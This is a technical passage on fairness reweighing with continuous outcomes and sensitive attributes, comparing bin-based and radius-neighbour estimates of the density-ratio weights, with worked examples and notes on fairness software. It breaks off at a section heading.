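# Estimating reweighing weights when the outcome and the sensitive attribute are both continuous: bins, radius neighbours and kernel density estimation

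## Reweighing, and why counting fails for continuous data

Reweighing is a method for making a predictive model fairer by changing how much each training example counts. It leaves the data and labels unchanged but gives every example a weight, so that in training an example of weight 2 counts as two examples and one of weight 0.5 counts as half. The model builder chooses weights that make the outcome independent of a sensitive attribute in the weighted data. The outcome, Y, is what the model learns to predict, such as a town's crime rate or whether a firm hires an applicant. The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic on which predictions should not improperly depend, such as sex, age or the racial make-up of an area.

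Reweighing was developed for classification, where A and Y are both categorical and a few counts give the weights exactly. In many real problems, A is continuous, such as an age or a percentage, and so is Y, such as a price or a rate. The formula for the weights still applies, but its terms can no longer be found by counting. They have to be estimated, and the choices made in estimating them can change the weights a great deal.

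### The formula, on ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, take the probability that a combination of values would have if A and Y were independent, and divide it by the probability the combination has in the data:

W(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Their worked example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. The firm accepted four of the men and two of the women. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were independent, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all applicants would be accepted women. The actual figure is 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the weights for the other three combinations of sex and outcome.

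| Combination | Applicants | Share if independent | Share in the data | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |

Before weighting, 80% of the men and 40% of the women got the job. After weighting, the rate is 60% for both. Weighting equalises the rates in general because the weighted share of any combination is P(a, y) × W(a, y), and the denominator of W(a, y) cancels P(a, y). This leaves P(a) P(y), so the sensitive attribute and the outcome are independent. The totals also stay the same, with women still making up half the weighted applicants and 60% of applicants still getting the job. Kamiran and Calders wanted to preserve the totals because a bank with a fixed number of loans to give cannot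 use a correction that changes how many people qualify.

The formula's one requirement is that every combination independence would produce occurs in the data. Makar and D'Amour (2022) call this the overlap assumption in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. If the firm had rejected no men, the denominator for rejected men would be zero, and no weights on the other nine applicants could make up for their absence. The table only just meets this requirement, because it includes a single rejected man, a non-native graduate who applied for a healthcare job. His weight is 2, so anything peculiar to him counts double.

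### What the weights do for the predictions

Kamiran and Calders wanted predictions that are independent of A, known as demographic parity. They measured departures from it as the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. However, their weights act on the training data, and independence in that data does not guarantee independent predictions. They wrote only that a model trained on the reweighted data is "likely" to discriminate less.

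Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested that expectation on simulated data with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, running six classifiers with and without the weights over 3,000 repetitions. With logistic regression, and prevalences of 13.5% in one group and 10% in the other, the weights cut the gap in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Part of that reduction came from missing more true cases in the higher-prevalence group. When that group made up a fifth of the data, the share missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase.

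The weighting closed only about half the gap because it removes only about half the effect of group membership. For a logistic regression that has the group among its inputs, Ionescu and colleagues show that the weights shift each group's predicted log-odds by a constant, equal to the log-odds of the outcome in the whole population minus the log-odds in that group. Prevalences of 13.5% and 10% differ by 0.34 in log-odds, so the shifts bring the groups 0.34 closer together. But in the simulation, the effect of group membership was 0.7 for two people with the same other features. Those features vary so widely that they dilute the effect to 0.34 when the groups are compared as a whole.

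Many people also reject demographic parity as a criterion. If older patients really do have more heart disease, a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would violate it. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025), which extends reweighing to continuous data, aims instead for separation, which requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same Y. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation. Xi and Yu prove that a model trained with these weights satisfies separation on its training data, provided that the remaining features, X, are independent of A given Y. The proof assumes that each weight is the true weight, which is this report's term for the ratio computed from the exact probability densities.

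The argument is short. Start from the joint distribution of features, attribute and outcome, p(x, a, y), which equals p(a, y) p(x | a, y), and multiply it by the weight. The factor p(a, y) cancels:

p(x, a, y) W(a, y) = p(a) p(y) p(x | a, y)

Now use the assumption. If X is independent of A given Y, then p(x | a, y) is simply p(x | y), and the right-hand side becomes p(a) p(x, y). A model that learns the distribution of Y given its inputs from these weighted data has to divide by the total over all possible outcomes:

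p(a) p(x, y) / ∫ p(a) p(x, y′) dy′ = p(y | x)

The factor p(a) also cancels. The model has A as an input but does not use it, so its predictions depend only on x. Among people with the same y, the distribution of x does not depend on a. The distribution of the predictions therefore does not depend on a either, so the model satisfies separation.

Besides exact weights, the argument needs a model flexible enough to learn the weighted distribution exactly. The assumption about X, that A is related to the features only through the outcome, is harder to accept. In the census data that Kamiran and Calders used, the outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the sensitive attribute is sex, and one of the features records whether the person is a husband or a wife. That feature reveals sex even among people with the same outcome. When X contains a hundred or so socio-economic features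 and A is the racial make-up of a town, the assumption seems very unlikely to hold even roughly.

The last line of the proof, p(y | x), is also exactly what a model would learn from the unweighted data without A as an input. Wherever the assumption holds, removing A therefore achieves separation too, and the weights provide no further benefit.

The weights are easier to justify under a weaker condition. Makar and D'Amour study problems in which the outcome Y and the attribute A both shape the features, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both shape a chest X-ray. They assume that some part of the features contains everything the outcome contributed and is unaffected by A, and that a model can recover this part. The weights make A and Y independent, and in such data the best predictor uses only that part and satisfies separation. In a similar but smaller example, suppose a model is given A and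 one feature, X = Y + cA + noise. In the weighted data A carries no information about Y, so the model uses A only to subtract cA from X. This leaves Y plus noise, so separation holds. A model trained without the weights would also use A as evidence about Y, while a model that wasn't given A could not do the subtraction.

This condition also fails in ordinary cases. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions that look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. If A is age, it influences every part of the recording. They also exclude problems where the features cause the outcome, such as environmental risks that lead to heart disease. The simulation by Ionescu and colleagues is a problem of this kind, because group and features both affect the outcome. When the group of interest had the higher prevalence, the weights reduced the gap between the groups in missed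 cases from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, which is a large improvement but does not achieve separation.

One also cannot expect a model to satisfy both separation and demographic parity. Makar and D'Amour prove that their best predictor, which satisfies separation, violates demographic parity in any population where A and Y are dependent. If Y rises with A and predictions follow Y, average predictions also rise with A. Kamiran and Calders' goal therefore conflicts with Xi and Yu's in exactly the data for which anyone would consider reweighing. Even when a model's builder used these weights, someone has to measure which criterion the model meets.

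### Why counting fails

Take n people with exactly recorded ages and incomes, so that no age and no income occurs twice. Each person's age has a share of 1/n in the data, each income has a share of 1/n, and each pair has a share of 1/n. The formula gives

W = (1/n)(1/n) / (1/n) = 1/n

for everybody. Only the relative size of the weights matters in training, so equal weights are the same as no weights, and the dependence between age and income is fully intact. Nothing goes wrong in the computation: no division by zero, no warning, and a column of valid positive numbers at the end.

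Counting does more harm when only one variable has ties. Suppose age is recorded in whole years and every income is unique. A person's age then has the share n(a)/n, where n(a) is the number of people of that age, and the other two shares are still 1/n, so the weight is n(a)/n. Since all people of the same age get the same weight, the distribution of income at each age is unchanged. The weights therefore remove none of the dependence, but they do distort the age distribution. If the data hold 200 people aged 30 and 50 people aged 70, each 30-year-old gets four times the weight of a 70-year-old, and the 30-year-olds as a group go from four times the influence of the 70-year-olds to sixteen times. This failure is easy to miss because the weights vary from person to person and look plausible in a histogram.

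The mean weight can reveal this failure. Correct weights average 1, as they do for the ten applicants. With no ties at all, the counted weights average 1/n, because n people occupy only n of the n² combinations that independence would fill. A mean far below 1 is therefore a reason to stop, but this check can miss the failure if the program has rescaled the weights.

Standard software follows the categorical formula. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, computes four ratios of counts, one for each pairing of a privileged or unprivileged group with a favourable or unfavourable label. Its later interface stores the reweighing factors in a table with one row per group and one column per class. Building such a table from exact ages and incomes requires deciding which ages and which incomes to treat as the same.

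### Density, bias and variance

A continuous variable has no probability of taking one exact value, and what replaces it is the density, the probability per unit of length. If 8% of people are between 38 and 42 years old, the average density of age over that stretch is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02 per year. For a pair of variables, density is probability per unit of area. Reweighing needs the density of A, the density of Y and the density of the pair, and the units cancel in the ratio:

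w(a, y) = p(a) p(y) / p(a, y)

We can't observe a density directly, so in practice we estimate it at a point from the number of examples near that point. The smoothing parameter defines what counts as near. Depending on the method, it is the width of a bin, the radius of a neighbourhood or the bandwidth of a kernel, and it sets how widely the estimate averages over nearby examples.

Widening the window used to estimate a density usually lowers the variance of the estimate but raises its bias. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from many samples, and variance measures how much the estimate fluctuates from one sample to the next. Suppose we take 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimate its density at 0, where the true value is 0.399. A window from −0.1 to 0.1 catches about 80 draws. The estimate has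 almost no bias, but the count fluctuates by about 11%. A window from −1 to 1 catches about 683 draws, and the count fluctuates by only 2%. However, the estimate averages 0.341, which is 14% too low, because the window includes values away from the peak, where the density is lower.

Reweighing gives everyone equal weights at both extremes of window size. When each window holds only the person at its centre, the estimate reduces to the counting failure. When each window holds the whole sample, all three densities are the same for every person. A useful smoothing parameter lies between these extremes. There the corrections are partial, noisy or both, and some dependence between A and Y, called residual dependence below, remains after weighting.

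### A case with a known answer

With real data the true weights are unknown, which makes it hard to tell a good estimate from a bad one. A case that one can solve exactly helps. Let A and Y both be standard normal, with correlation r. The product of their separate densities is

p(a) p(y) = (1 / 2π) exp( −(a² + y²) / 2 )

and their joint density is

p(a, y) = (1 / (2π √(1 − r²))) exp( −(a² − 2ray + y²) / (2(1 − r²)) )

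Dividing one by the other and collecting terms gives the true weight:

w(a, y) = √(1 − r²) exp( (r²(a² + y²) − 2ray) / (2(1 − r²)) )

At r = 0, every weight is 1. At r = 0.4, a moderate correlation, some values are:

| Position (a, y) | True weight at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.92 |
| (1, 1) | 0.69 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 |
| (1, −1) | 1.79 |
| (2, −2) | 13.2 |
| (3, −3) | 370 |

Reweighing lowers the weight of people whose A and Y are both high or both low, because they are more common than they would be under independence. It raises the weight of people with one high and one low value, who are rarer than they would be under independence. The increases are much larger than the decreases. Going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) lowers the weight from 0.69 to 0.29, while going from (1, −1) to (2, −2) raises it from 1.79 to 13.2.

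The large weights also occur where there is the least data to estimate them from. In a sample of 1,000 people, a square of side 0.2 centred on (0, 0) will contain about 7, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the joint density is uncertain by nearly 40% even where the data are densest. The same square centred on (2, −2) contains about one person in 110,000. The denominator of the ratio is the difficult part for every estimator, because it is a density in two dimensions rather than one and it affects the weight most where it is nearly zero.

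### When even the true weights are too uneven

Suppose that somebody knew the true weights and had nothing to estimate. Uneven weights still have a cost, because a weighted average in which a few examples dominate is as unsteady as an average over a few examples. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

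The ten applicants' weights sum to 10 and the squared weights sum to 12.1, so reweighing reduces the effective sample size from 10 to 100 / 12.1, or about 8.3.

In the normal example one can work out the cost exactly. Replace a and y by their scaled difference and sum:

z₁ = (a − y) / √(2(1 − r)) and z₂ = (a + y) / √(2(1 + r))

In the original, unweighted data these are two independent standard normal variables, and the true weight takes a simpler form:

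w = √(1 − r²) exp( r(z₁² − z₂²) / 2 )

For a standard normal z, the mean of exp(s z²) is 1 / √(1 − 2s) as long as s is below 1/2, and infinite otherwise. Applying this with s = r/2 and s = −r/2 confirms that the mean weight is 1. Squaring the weight doubles the exponent, so s becomes r and −r, and the mean squared weight is

(1 − r²) × 1/√(1 − 2r) × 1/√(1 + 2r) = (1 − r²) / √(1 − 4r²)

Because the mean weight is 1, the effective sample size in a large sample is n divided by this number.

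| Correlation r | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size, as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 0.45 | 1.83 | 55% |
| 0.49 | 3.82 | 26% |
| 0.5 or more | infinite | tends to 0 as n grows |

The weights reduce the effective sample size only slightly up to r = 0.3, but by 29% at r = 0.4. From r = 0.5 on, their mean square is infinite. The same holds for negative correlations of the same size, with the roles of the sum and the difference swapped. Overlap does not prevent this. The normal density is positive for every combination of A and Y at any correlation short of ±1, including correlations where the mean square is infinite.

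The threshold at r = 1/2 is an instance of a general result. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri study training on data from one distribution, the source, using exactly known weights to imitate another, the target. For normal distributions, they find that the mean squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than √2/2, about 0.71, times the target's. In reweighing, the source is the data as collected and the target is the version in which a and y are independent. Along the direction a − y, the ratio of the source's standard deviation to the target's is √(1 − r), which exceeds √2/2 exactly when r is below 1/2.

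They also ran a simulation on a simple two-dimensional classification problem. When the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, learning succeeded quickly. When it was 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed near 50%, no better than chance, even with 5,000 training examples and perfect weights. In the normal example, those ratios correspond to correlations of about 0.44 and 0.91.

The mean squared weight is infinite in theory at r = 0.5, but it is finite in any real sample. Among 10,000 people, the most extreme value of z₁ will be around 3.9 in either direction. If everything beyond that is left out, the mean squared weight at r = 0.5 is 1.65, which gives an effective sample size of about 61%. At r = 0.7 the same calculation gives 4.4, or a little under a quarter of the sample. So performance does not drop suddenly at r = 0.5. A guest post on R-bloggers (2015) makes the same observation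 about importance sampling, which also uses ratios of densities: with a finite number of draws, there is no sharp change where the variance becomes infinite, and results are already bad a little before that point. The post describes the upper tail of the weights by a shape parameter k, with infinite variance from k = 1/2 upward, and its example has k ≈ 0.475. In the normal example, k is the absolute value of the correlation.

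An effective sample size computed from one's own weights leaves out the rare people who happen not to be in the sample, and they are the ones with the largest weights. At r = 0.5 the computed figure can be 61% when the theoretical one is zero. If one of these people does appear in the sample, their record can have a very large effect. At r = 0.7, a single record with z₁ = 3.9 and z₂ = 0, perhaps a data-entry error, counts as much as about 146 average ones. A low effective sample size is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a high one is weaker evidence that there is none, particularly when A and Y are strongly correlated.

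### The same ratio in epidemiology

People who need these weights for continuous data have a second literature to draw on, under another name. Since P(a, y) = P(y) P(a | y), the reweighing formula simplifies to

P(a) P(y) / P(a, y) = P(a) / P(a | y)

Epidemiologists call this ratio the stabilised inverse probability weight and write it f(A) / f(A | C). Here A is an exposure, such as the dose of a drug, and C stands for the confounders, characteristics that influence both the exposure and the disease under study. Weighting makes the exposure independent of the confounders, just as reweighing makes the sensitive attribute independent of the outcome Y. The approach goes back to *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000), which introduced a class of causal models and weighted estimators for them. The unstabilised weight is 1 / f(A | C).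 Putting f(A) in the numerator keeps people from getting enormous weights merely because their exposure is rare in the whole population.

After weighting the data, an epidemiologist estimates the effect of A on a third variable, the disease, while a fairness analyst trains a model to predict Y itself. C also usually contains several variables, while Y is only one. But the computational problem is the same. For a continuous exposure, epidemiologists have to choose a way to estimate a density and deal with a few very large weights. They often truncate these weights, which makes the results more stable but restores some of the dependence between A and C.

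## Estimating the weights with bins

The simplest way around the counting failure is to count over intervals instead of exact values. Binning cuts each continuous variable into intervals and treats each interval as a category, after which the formula for the job applicants works unchanged. The analyst first chooses cut points for A and for Y, which together divide the data into a grid of cells. Then everyone in a cell gets the same weight:

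w = (n_A × n_Y) / (n × n_AY)

Here n_A is the number of people in the same interval of A, n_Y the number in the same interval of Y, n_AY the number in the same cell, and n the number in the whole sample.

This also estimates the density ratio. The bin widths cancel, so the bins can have different widths. The bins are used only to compute the weights, and the model still trains on the original values of A and Y.

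### Eight people and two cut points

The table gives the weights of eight people for two choices of cut points. A and Y are in standardised units, where 0 is the population average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In the first choice, both cuts are at 0. In the second, the cut on A moves to 0.3.

| Person | A | Y | Weight, both cuts at 0 | Weight, cut on A at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.625 |
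| 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.67 | 0.625 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.625 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 6.5 |

With both cuts at 0, each half of A and each half of Y holds four people, so each of the four cells would hold two people if A and Y were independent. Instead, three people are low on both variables, three are high on both, and the fourth and fifth people are each alone in a mixed cell. These two each get a weight of 2/1 = 2, and each of the other six gets 2/3. The weighted count is then two in every cell.

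Moving the cut on A to 0.3 reclassifies only the fifth person, whose A is 0.1. This person was the only one with high A and low Y, and now shares a cell with three others who are low on both. The fifth person's weight falls from 2 to 0.625, although their data are the same.

The move also leaves nobody with high A and low Y. Independence would put 3/8 × 4/8 of the sample there, or 1.5 people, so the weights sum to 1.5 less than the sample size. A and Y are still not independent in the weighted data, because people with high Y hold half the weight in the low-A group and all of it in the high-A group. The high-A group also falls from 37.5% of the sample to 23% of the weight.

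If the cell for high A and low Y is empty, weights can make A and Y independent only by discarding everyone with high A or everyone with low Y. The cell's weighted share is always zero, and independence requires it to equal the share of high A times the share of low Y, so one of those two shares would have to be zero. The practical remedy is to merge bins or move a cut until every cell has someone in it. If the combination doesn't exist in the population, this only hides the lack of overlap inside a larger cell.

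### Dependence inside the cells

Even the first set of weights, where no cell was empty, only reduced the correlation between the actual values of A and Y from 0.93 to 0.85. The weights make the *intervals* independent, but everyone in a cell has the same weight, so any dependence within a cell remains. For instance, A and Y still increase together across the sixth, seventh and eighth people.

The normal example shows how large this bias can be. With a correlation of 0.4 and both variables split at the median, the share of people in each matching quadrant (both high or both low) is

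1/4 + arcsin(0.4) / 2π = 31.5%

and the share in each mixed quadrant is 18.5%. Dividing 25% by these shares gives weights of 0.79 and 1.35, which are far more even than the true weights. After weighting, the average of A × Y is 0.236 and the variance of each variable is 0.934, which leaves a correlation of 0.25. That figure assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample wouldn't lower it.

Narrower bins leave less correlation. Bins one standard deviation wide, with cuts at the whole numbers, leave about 0.07, and bins half as wide leave about 0.02.

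Coarse splits are common in practice. For one set of experiments on crime data, Oneto, Donini and Pontil's *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* divided US communities into two groups by their percentage of Black residents. The groups contained 970 and 1,024 communities, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on the dataset's scale. Weights built on that split could equalise the two averages, but they could not correct any relation between crime and racial make-up within either group. Coarse outcomes have the same problem. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that disease severity is often continuous, and sorting patients into "disease present" and "disease absent" hides real differences among those in the same category.

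Because the weights are constant within cells, they also jump at the cell boundaries. In the median split, the weight at Y = 1 drops from 1.35 to 0.79 as A rises past 0, while the true weight is about 1.01 on both sides.

### Too many bins

Narrow bins reduce the bias but leave few people in each cell. Suppose 1,000 people come from the normal example and the analyst cuts each variable into ten bins of 100 people. The 100 cells of the grid hold ten people each on average, but the cell for the lowest tenth of A and the highest tenth of Y should hold only 1.6. One person alone in that cell gets a weight of 10, two people get 5 each, and three get 3.3 each. In about one sample in five the cell is empty, so the weights can't correct for it.

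With thirty bins per variable, there are 900 cells for 1,000 people. About a third of the cells would be empty even if A and Y were independent, and more would be empty if they were dependent. When all bins hold equal numbers of people, the mean weight equals the share of cells that are occupied, so here it would fall below about 0.67. Narrowing the bins until each person has their own bin for each variable brings back the counting failure.

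Oneto and colleagues found a related limit with a different technique. They constrained their models to have about equal average errors across groups within each outcome bin. On the crime data, one version of their model had an average error of 9.0% with five or ten bins and 14.8% with twenty. On the grades of 5,000 university students, the average error was 13.7% with five bins, 14.1% with ten and 22.4% with twenty. They attribute the rise to the larger number of constraints. Their measure of unfairness fell at the same time, but it depends on the same bins, so some of that improvement may come from the change in bins itself.

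Small cells are a problem partly because binning discards the order of the intervals. Shuffling the intervals of A would leave every weight the same, so the estimate for a cell with one person in it can't be improved using information from a well-filled neighbouring cell, even though the true weight changes smoothly from one to the next.

### Where to put the cuts

Equal-width bins, such as ten-year age bands, are the easiest to explain and give the same resolution everywhere. Oneto and colleagues divided the share of Black residents into five bins of width 0.2. Equal-width bins work badly for skewed variables. If incomes run from zero to a million dollars, ten equal-width bins put nearly everyone in the first, and a single extreme value can move all the cut points.

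Quantile bins hold equal numbers of people, so no row or column of the grid is short of data. They also don't depend on the scale, so taking the logarithm of income changes equal-width bins but not quantile bins. Their weakness is that they are wide in the tails, where the true weights vary most. The top tenth of a normal variable, for example, includes every value more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Bins of exactly equal size may also be impossible. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a boundary is a value, so people with identical values always land in the same bin. If 30% of a sample has no income, no choice of cuts produces ten bins of 10% each.

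A third source of cut points is law or custom. An age limit in a statute, a tax band or a school year has a meaning outside the data, stays the same across samples and is hard to adjust to get a desired result. To bin students by income, Oneto and colleagues used the university's five official tuition bands. They leave the choice of cuts to the user because the cuts should reflect which differences matter in the application. For example, they don't consider a difference in average grades of less than 5% of the mark range to be evidence of mistreatment.

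The law does not always set the boundaries between bins, though. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids age discrimination in lending. An analyst could still compare single years of age, a few broad classes, quantiles or commonly used age groups. The choice matters because people under 30 might fare as well as people over 60 while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

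Xi and Yu say they avoid bins because they would have to decide where to draw the lines and tune more settings by hand. The objection is fair, though it only partly favours the methods they chose instead, which have no cut points but still need a radius or a bandwidth.

### When the cut points change the finding

The best-documented case concerns the $50,000 income cutoff in the census data that Kamiran and Calders used. More than 300 fairness papers have relied on this dataset, known as UCI Adult. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a 1994 US survey and rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes. The cutoff was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model can be right about most Black people and women by nearly always predicting a low income. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall,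 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues then raised the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 in steps, training a new model at each step. Accuracy and the size of the fairness violations both changed substantially. They also applied three methods for achieving demographic parity, one acting before training, one during it and one after. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000, so a study using only the usual $50,000 threshold would make the loss look small. Reweighing was not among the three methods, but it depends at least as much on the choice of threshold, because its weights are computed directly from the thresholded Y.

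Cuts on the sensitive attribute can have similar effects. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) studied a model that labels photographs of women as attractive or not, a target they chose for its well-known bias. They divided the faces into four groups by skin lightness and hue, first with cuts from earlier research and then with cuts selected to show the largest differences between groups. One group was labelled attractive about as often as average under the earlier cuts, but the corresponding group under the new cuts was labelled attractive about 20 percentage points less often.

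The cuts also affected how well a correction worked. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions group by group, then measured the remaining dependence between predictions and continuous skin tone on a scale from 0 to 1. The dependence was 0.126 without correction, 0.095 using the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin types, and 0.039 using their own cuts. Accuracy was about 78% with either set of groups. They corrected predictions rather than weighting training data, but both methods treat everyone in a group alike and so ignore differences within it.

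A search for cuts can also make a disparity vanish. Asudeh and colleagues provide an algorithm that chooses cuts so that every bin has the same mix of groups. They intend it for organisations that publish binned data, and they say it does not guarantee fairness in later uses. Their toy example has eight red and eight blue people in order of income. Four bins of four put three red people and one blue person in the lowest bin, while bins of six, two, four and four people each contain as many red people as blue.

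The second set of cuts would be useless for reweighing because income bin and group are already independent, so every weight is 1. But income and group are still dependent within the bottom bin, where the blue people rank third, fifth and sixth. An analyst who wanted to avoid a correction could present those cuts as evidence that none is needed.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, call this kind of selection "fairness hacking", by analogy with searching for statistically significant results. They predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data with 61,440 combinations of design choices, and scored each resulting model in 28 ways, varying how they grouped people by race and which people they included. For 94.5% of the models, the choice of scoring alone changed the unfairness score by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

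The same study also contains evidence that bins sometimes matter little. Simson and colleagues tried four treatments each of age and income: no binning, fixed-width bins, three quantile bins and four quantile bins. The treatment of age was not among the ten most important effects on fairness. The treatment of income was among them only in combination with other choices, and each such combination explained at most 0.7% of the variation. But age and income were ordinary inputs in that study, where the sensitive attribute was race, whereas in reweighing the bins determine the correction.

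*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) measured demographic parity on continuous predictions with 20, 50 and 100 equal-width bins and with 50 quantile bins. The scores changed, and one of them rose markedly as the bins became finer, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same on every dataset. A ranking from one fixed grid may therefore be reliable even when the absolute level of unfairness is not. For weights, it is safest to fix the cuts before looking at the results and then repeat the calculation with a few other sets of cuts.

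### What speaks for bins

Despite these problems, bins have advantages. All the weights fit in a small table, which anybody with the counts can check by hand. Computing them takes one pass through the data, so even millions of records are manageable. As long as no cell is empty, the weights also preserve the totals, as they did for the job applicants.

Bins also handle values shared by many records, such as people with no income or towns with no Black residents, by treating each such value as its own category. A density is not defined at these values, because a positive share of the records lies on an interval of zero length.

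Bins also limit extreme weights. The largest possible weight is n_A × n_Y / n, which goes to a person alone in a cell. With 1,000 people and ten quantile bins per variable, this maximum is 10, whereas the true weight at (3, −3) in the normal example is 370. At a correlation of 0.4, the median split gives an effective sample size of 93% of n, compared with 71% for the true weights. But bins leave some of the dependence in place, as truncated weights do in epidemiology.

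When a rule refers to categories, bins can match them exactly. If a regulator will compare borrowers above and below a certain age, weights built on that cut address the comparison directly, but they may do little about differences at other ages. In *Fair Forests*, Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2017) trained decision trees on credit data for 1,000 people. One tree was trained with a penalty for separating people under 25 from older people. Its average predictions for those two groups differed by 0.008, but at the worst other age cut the difference was 0.022. Raff and colleagues suggest that discrimination remained possible at ages close to the cut, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30.

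A second tree, with a penalty on age as a continuous variable, had differences of 0.005 at both age 25 and the worst cut, and was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate. These differences are small and come from a small dataset. When Raff and colleagues predicted days in hospital for a much larger group of patients, the tree protected at a single age did slightly better at the worst cut than the one protected on continuous age.

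### What the software accepts

Existing reweighing tools generally expect categories and leave users to create them. The reweighing function in AIF360 has no setting for bins, so binning happens earlier, often in the code that loads the data, where it is easy to overlook. For a widely used German credit dataset, one AIF360 loader treats people over 25 as privileged by default, while another treats people aged 25 or over as privileged, so people aged exactly 25 change groups with the choice of loader. An earlier version of the first loader, in AIF360's *german dataset*, also used 25 or over, and both versions cite Kamiran and Calders for their rule. Users can set their own cut by passing a function to the loader, as *tutorial credit scoring* demonstrates. The second loader can also leave age continuous, but then the user has to bin it before reweighing.

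The R package mlr3fairness has two reweighing operators, one of which attaches weights to the training examples. Both accept only classification tasks, so users have to convert a continuous outcome into classes first.

The Python library Holistic AI restricts the sensitive attribute further, to two groups. According to its *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.reweighing*, the function takes two yes-or-no lists of group membership and treats every distinct outcome value as a class. It looks up a weight for each pairing of group and outcome value, including pairings that nobody has, so a continuous outcome will probably cause an error. Binning the outcome first avoids the error, but a continuous A must still be split into two groups. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.4, splitting A at its median leaves a correlation of about 0.16, however finely Y is binned.

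## Estimating the weights by counting neighbours within a radius

Bins give poor weights to people who happen to sit near an edge. Counting neighbours avoids this by giving each person an interval centred on their own values. The analyst chooses a radius r and makes three counts for each person. N_a is the number of people whose A is within r of that person's A, N_y is the same for Y, and N_ay is the number of people within r on both. The weight is

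w = N_a N_y / (n N_ay)

where n is the sample size. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, 200 people are close to someone on A, 150 are close on Y and 10 are close on both. If A and Y were independent, 20% × 15% = 3% of the sample, or 30 people, would be close on both. There are only 10, so the weight is 30/10 = 3.

As with bins, this estimates the density ratio because the widths cancel. The density p(a) is roughly N_a / (2rn), and p(y) is roughly N_y / (2rn). The people within r of the given values of both a and y lie in a square of area 4r², so p(a, y) is roughly N_ay / (4r²n).

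A count of N people fluctuates by about √N from one sample to the next, a relative error of 1/√N. This error is 7% for the count of 200 and 8% for the count of 150, but 32% for the joint count of 10. Nearly all the uncertainty in the weight therefore comes from the joint count. With 7 people in the square instead of 10, the weight would be 4.3, and with 13 it would be 2.3.

### A bin centred on each person

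Counting neighbours within a radius is a form of kernel density estimation, the subject of the next section, that uses the simplest possible bump, a flat box centred on each example. *Density Estimation*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, calls this box a top-hat kernel. *The naive estimator*, a page from Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook hosted by the astronomy database NED, describes the result as an attempt to build a histogram in which every point is at the centre of its bin. This removes the need to choose where the bins go, but we still have to choose their width.

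Centring the window clearly improves the estimate near what was a bin edge. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.4, the true weight at (0, 1) is 1.01. The median-split estimate jumps from 1.35 to 0.79 at that point, while the neighbour estimate is 1.00 with a radius of 0.5 and unlimited data.

Counting neighbours removes the arbitrary edges of bins, but it shouldn't be expected to remove more of the dependence between the outcome and the sensitive attribute at the same width. A radius of 0.5 makes a window one standard deviation wide. With unlimited data, its weights leave a correlation of about 0.08, and bins of the same width leave about 0.07.

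The neighbour weights also don't preserve the totals exactly, whereas bin weights do when no cell is empty. In this example the neighbour weights average 0.97 even with unlimited data.

The weights still jump, though in smaller steps and at different places for different people. According to NED's page, an estimate built from boxes is flat except at the edges of the boxes, where it changes abruptly. In the example with counts of 200, 150 and 10, if a person who is already close on A moves slightly and becomes close on Y as well, N_y rises to 151 and N_ay to 11, so the weight falls from 3 to 2.7. When N_ay is 1, one more person close on both roughly halves the weight.

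### Squares and circles
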